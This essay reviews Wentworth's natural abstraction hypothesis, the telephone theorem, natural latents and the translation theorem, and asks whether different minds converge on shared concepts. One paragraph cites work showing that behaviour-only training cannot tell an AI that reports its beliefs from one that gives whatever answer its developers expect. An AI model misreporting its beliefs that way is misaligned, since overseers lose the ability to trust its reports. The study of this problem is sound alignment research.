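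A plateau may be at zero information, though. Information about the gear probably has one plateau across the workshop, where the gear's speed is easy to measure, and another from some way outside the building to Andromeda, where no information is left. The bound guarantees only that the information is flat over most doublings of distance, and the second plateau alone could satisfy it.

The bound is also weak unless M₀ contains little information. If M₀ is the state of every atom in the gear, the nearest blanket might carry 10²⁴ bits about it, and each of the 78 doublings could then lose an enormous amount of information. The useful bound came from choosing to predict "rotation speed to one part in a thousand", which is already the concept the argument was supposed to derive.

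Wentworth agreed with the critics about finite distances. He defended his informal proofs partly by saying that he had not yet found the right way to handle approximation and did not want to formalise the wrong version. He also admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems. His later work took up that problem and led to the theory in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

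### Premise 4: the choice of variables does not matter

All of Wentworth's definitions start from a system already divided into variables, and a different division can give a different answer. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with two particles on a line, which are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each position reveals the sign of the other, so the sign is redundant information. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass still has a sign, but the distance gives no information about it, so the sign is no longer redundant.

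Suppose the two particles are both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability, and each position has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1/4. The two positions share almost exactly 1 bit of information, while the centre of mass and the distance, which describe the same particles, share none. If we resample each position in turn, given the other, the sign will usually survive for thousands of rounds, because the position left in place almost always determines the sign of the new one. If we resample the centre of mass given the distance, the sign is lost the first time, because the distance carries no information about it.

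Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division because its interactions are local. He argued that it makes no sense to define variables that mix the states of five far-apart patches of space, and that an evolving creature's senses would not mix them that way. One can still choose how to describe each patch, but he held that this choice does not affect which information is shared between patches.

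Jenner was tentatively sceptical. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which seems reasonable even though the description involves every particle at once. It is also hard to permit only local changes of variables, because many small changes in overlapping neighbourhoods can produce variables that mix the whole system.

Wentworth's reply partly succeeds for the telephone theorem itself. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling of a message, so describing the particles in a blanket by their centre of mass and distances instead of their positions doesn't change it. It does depend on which particles belong to which blanket, and locality gives good reason to build blankets from neighbouring patches of space. But locality doesn't determine which sequence of blankets to follow, as Filan's antennas show.

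Locality is also less helpful with concepts that have no clear location. One commenter on the resampling post gave "it is nighttime" and "illegal" as examples. The premise is most plausible for gears and trees, because they occupy definite regions of space.

### Mathematics and claims about the universe

None of the four premises is a theorem as it stands. For premise 1, the mathematics shows that information about the start of a Markov chain cannot grow, but only physics can show that most of it disappears. Premise 2 is a claim about our universe, since we can easily invent chains that preserve as much information as we like. For premise 3, the finite bound is mathematical, but whether the information levels off above zero at the distances where people use a concept depends on the object and its surroundings. For premise 4, the mathematics covers relabelling within a blanket, but the case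 for a preferred set of blankets rests on the locality of physical law.

The critics strongly agree that good low-dimensional summaries exist at large distances, but they think the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition, and they advise against treating the theorems as significant support. Wentworth has always described the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly empirical. Yet *Natural Abstractions* had no major experiments to report in March 2023, almost two years after he announced his project to test the hypothesis. He had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells that switch on and off, and had basically failed. A more local version had worked quite well on a neural network that generates images, but he had not written up either result.

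## Natural latents and translation between ontologies

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to model the world. According to *The Telephone Theorem*, all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and each agent that relies on them has estimates of some part of it. If this were true, ontology identification would largely consist of matching human concepts to structures inside an AI's model, because a human concept such as "carbon" and some structure in the AI's model would be estimates of the same part of the global ontology.

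Wentworth warned that the ideas in this part of the post were still under development. The theorem gives a different summary for each sequence of blankets, so it could not establish a single ontology on its own. He spent much of the next four years looking for a better definition.

Wentworth's first attempt, in February 2022, was a resampling process that preserves only redundant information, meaning information that several parts of the system contain. Resampling any small patch of a gear preserves the gear's rotation speed, because the other patches also reveal it, but erases the jitter of the patch's atoms, which is not recorded elsewhere. His proof sketch relied on the same faulty step as his later argument for exponential families.

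In May 2023 Wentworth published the Lightcone Theorem, which is exact for a finite number of steps. The resampling starts from a typical state of the system and runs for T steps, each of which redraws some variables that are not neighbours of one another. The effects of each random draw spread by at most one link per step, so two variables at least 2T links apart depend on separate draws and are independent given the starting state. The starting state acts as the summary, but it is as large as the system. Wentworth still needed to shrink it and to handle approximation. Natural latents, which he developed later that year with his colleague David Lorell, solved most of the approximation problem.

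### The translation theorem

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal workings. Wentworth and Lorell ask when translation between such theories is still possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant chunks of a gas. Both agents assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each explains the observations with latents, which are unobserved variables in the agent's model, and Bob's latents may be nothing like Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is.

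The answer uses two conditions. A latent M mediates if X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so that I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0. For example, the rolls of a die are independent given its bias. A latent R is redundant if one can work it out from either observation alone, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For example, one can work out the colour of a bicycle from any of several small patches of its photograph. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, because one can determine it precisely from any large chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are almost independent given the temperature.

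The central result is that any mediator M determines any redundant latent R. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal R, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M, so it is a function of M.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses algebra instead, and for two observations an argument of this kind takes two steps:

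H(R|M) ≤ I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|X₁)

I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₂).

The first line splits the uncertainty about R into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second holds because X₂ nearly determines R, so X₁ can reveal little more about R than it reveals about X₂. Together they give

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

If M nearly mediates and R is nearly redundant, M nearly determines R.

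The translation theorem follows quickly. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so his determines hers. For the converse, suppose that Alice's latent mediates and is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he chooses. Bob could choose X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, or X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it redundant and hence natural.

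The guarantee runs in only one direction, so Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's, as it does if he records every molecule in one chunk. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. The one-way result is more useful for ontology identification because only the human concept has to be natural. An AI's latents could be bizarre and still contain it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this as a bridge between the internals of a neural network's model and a human's model. The same reasoning applies when scientific theories change. If "carbon" is a natural latent over two sets of observations, any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains what the two sets share must determine it, even if carbon atoms are no longer basic objects.

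In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is roughly whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is almost redundant, because the second batch predicts it well unless the coin is close to fair, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Their general bound adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The inequality above has a separate term for each redundancy error, and one of these is zero because the first batch contains its own median, so the bound improves to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits (the author's own calculation).

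### The link to the telephone theorem

Exact redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint. Two variables have an exact natural latent if and only if they are independent given the value of such a constraint. For example, in a random walk on a square, the diagonal the walker is on is a natural latent between consecutive positions, because once we know the diagonal, knowing her exact corner doesn't help us predict the next one.

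In the chain where players copy one bit perfectly and another with 10% noise, neighbours have no exact natural latent between them, because their noisy bits are correlated too. But only 0.008 bits of that correlation remain between the original message and the tenth player, so the perfectly copied bit is very nearly a natural latent between those two. Wentworth and Lorell call this timescale separation, meaning that one part of the state persists while the rest has time to randomise.

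The main gain over the telephone theorem is that these bounds hold for any two variables in a finite system, without taking a limit. But the errors are averages, so a rare failure barely raises them even if it is important. A translation that fails unpredictably once in a thousand cases adds only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty.

Many pairs of variables have no good natural latent. For two bits that agree 90% of the time, the best candidate is a copy of one of them, which still has a total error of 0.47 bits. Even the bias of Carol's coin fails the strict definition, because it is a real number and no batch of flips can determine all of its infinitely many digits.

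Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser "stochastic" condition for such cases, which requires only that each observation add little information about the latent once the other is known. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with comparable errors, and they announced a proof in 2025. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours.

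*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) proves the conjecture. Lorell developed the proof using AI models and checked it with the proof-verification program Lean. The deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's, and contributors have since cut that factor to 96. Even a factor of 96 is too large to help with Carol's coin. Each batch provides about half a bit about the bias that the other doesn't, so the stochastic latent's total error is about one bit and the bound is roughly 96 bits. A useless latent that always equals zero has a total error of 3.9 bits (the author's own calculations). Lorell expects the best possible factor to be between about 2 and 5.

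### What the theorem assumes

The least realistic assumption is that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, since alignment researchers worry most about AIs that predict better than people. The proof doesn't require identical predictions. A redundant latent is a function of the observations, so one can compute it inside Bob's model, and the guarantee still holds if f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) nearly always agree according to Bob. If Alice believes that both ends of a room always have the same temperature, but Bob knows about a draught, her concept "the temperature of the room" rightly loses its guarantee because the two ends can differ in Bob's model.

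Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. A different split can leave nothing redundant, as in the two-particle example of the previous section. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can find a shared split, which need not cover everything either of them observes.

Finally, Bob's latents must account for everything the observations have in common. An agent that memorised a table of which values occur together could predict perfectly without any latents. A neural network may come closer to meeting this requirement. If it predicts X₂ from X₁ as well as possible, and all the information passes through one layer, that layer mediates between them. Bob's latent is then the whole layer, though, and the theorem does not show where in the layer Alice's concept is.

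### A translation can exist and be unusable

Lang, Chan and Jenner raised the deeper problem that information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two cells from the same body, whose shared genome is roughly a natural latent. Bob stores only a scrambled version of the genome, made with a one-way function that gives each genome a different output. His latent still determines the genome, so the translation theorem still applies, but nobody could carry out the translation.

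This extreme case is unlikely in an AI that uses its concepts. Bob has to predict the cells from what he stores, which he could hardly do if he couldn't unscramble it. But his decoding might be spread across a large network in a form that no person could follow. Wentworth fully agreed with the objection in 2023 and said that representation was the main thing he was working on.

Two years later the problem was still open. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) lists the telephone theorem and natural latents among the pieces already worked out "to varying extents". It summarises the theorem as the claim that information which travels over a nontrivial time or distance must be approximately conserved. This summary again leaves out the early losses that the theorem allows.

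The natural latents framework adds that such information is redundant, and that if it also mediates, it includes all the information that travels. Natural latents determine which information a high-level description needs but constrain its format much less. They also don't determine the laws that relate high-level variables, such as the gas laws that connect pressure and temperature. Wentworth calls natural latents a "major foothold" and says his main work is now to find the next one.

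Training an AI to answer questions in human terms may not avoid the representation problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to make an AI report what it believes. In their example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot observe. It could report its belief, or it could give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. Both policies can earn full marks in training, even if the developers' judgements there are all right. A method that inspected the AI's internals could tell the two policies apart, but it would require knowing how the AI represents sunshine.

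### Do real minds converge?

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument that minds will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel. It also contains every other redundant latent, which suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. The translation theorem guarantees only that Bob's latents contain Alice's concept, and he might never single it out.

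Their 2025 paper cites evidence from neural networks. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside them, engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks, and Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common representations. In 2023, Lang, Chan and Jenner had found the evidence more mixed. Vision networks with different designs often learned similar circuits, but separate training runs of the same language model generalised differently. On a small algebra task, networks learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

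Convergence among these networks is also weak evidence about minds in general. The networks learned from photographs, text and code that people produced, so shared data could explain much of their similarity. Language models provide the weakest evidence, because the words they learn from already stand for human categories. Wentworth has warned that anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused". He prefers to study image generators, since pixels have a simpler relation to the physical world than words do.

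In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months working on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image generator. They hoped these latents would match human concepts better than the latents in earlier editors had. The editor did not work very well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because they learned so little from its failure.

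*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost always because the minds themselves are similar. One of its examples is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a black central square with a white rim. If both must keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the concept "top half" and the second the concept "rim".

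Wentworth replied that minds with different goals and senses should still converge if they share an environment and their goals reward general-purpose ability. People cannot see radio waves, but the concept became useful to them as their capabilities grew. He accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable minds with different goals did not converge.

The game is not a strong counterexample, because each round starts from a random grid, so the pixels share no information and "top half" is not a natural latent. But Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of ability. His prediction for weaker systems is more useful. They should use different selections from one discrete set of concepts, with no continuum of blends between them.

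Redundancy also depends on scale. Temperature is redundant across large chunks of gas but not across individual molecules, because the energies of a million molecules give the temperature to within about 0.1%, while an estimate from a single molecule is typically off by about 80% (author's calculation). Critics of the hypothesis infer that concepts are relative to an observer's scale. That seems right, but it leaves room for a weaker hypothesis, that anyone who studies gas in large chunks will find temperature.

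The hardest concepts for alignment are the ones people care about most. A commenter on *The Plan* doubted that "love", "humour" and perhaps "consciousness" are as natural for an AI as for humans, because they may depend on the architecture of the human mind. The translation theorem partly answers this doubt. If either of two people's behaviour is enough to work out what love is, an AI that explains what their behaviour has in common must have latents that determine what love is, whether or not the AI feels anything similar.

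The commenter also worried about how people's values will develop as they learn more and reflect. People have not yet made the judgements that will come from this process. Unless present behaviour already reveals those judgements, they are not redundant across anything an AI can observe, so the theorem does not guarantee that its latents contain them.
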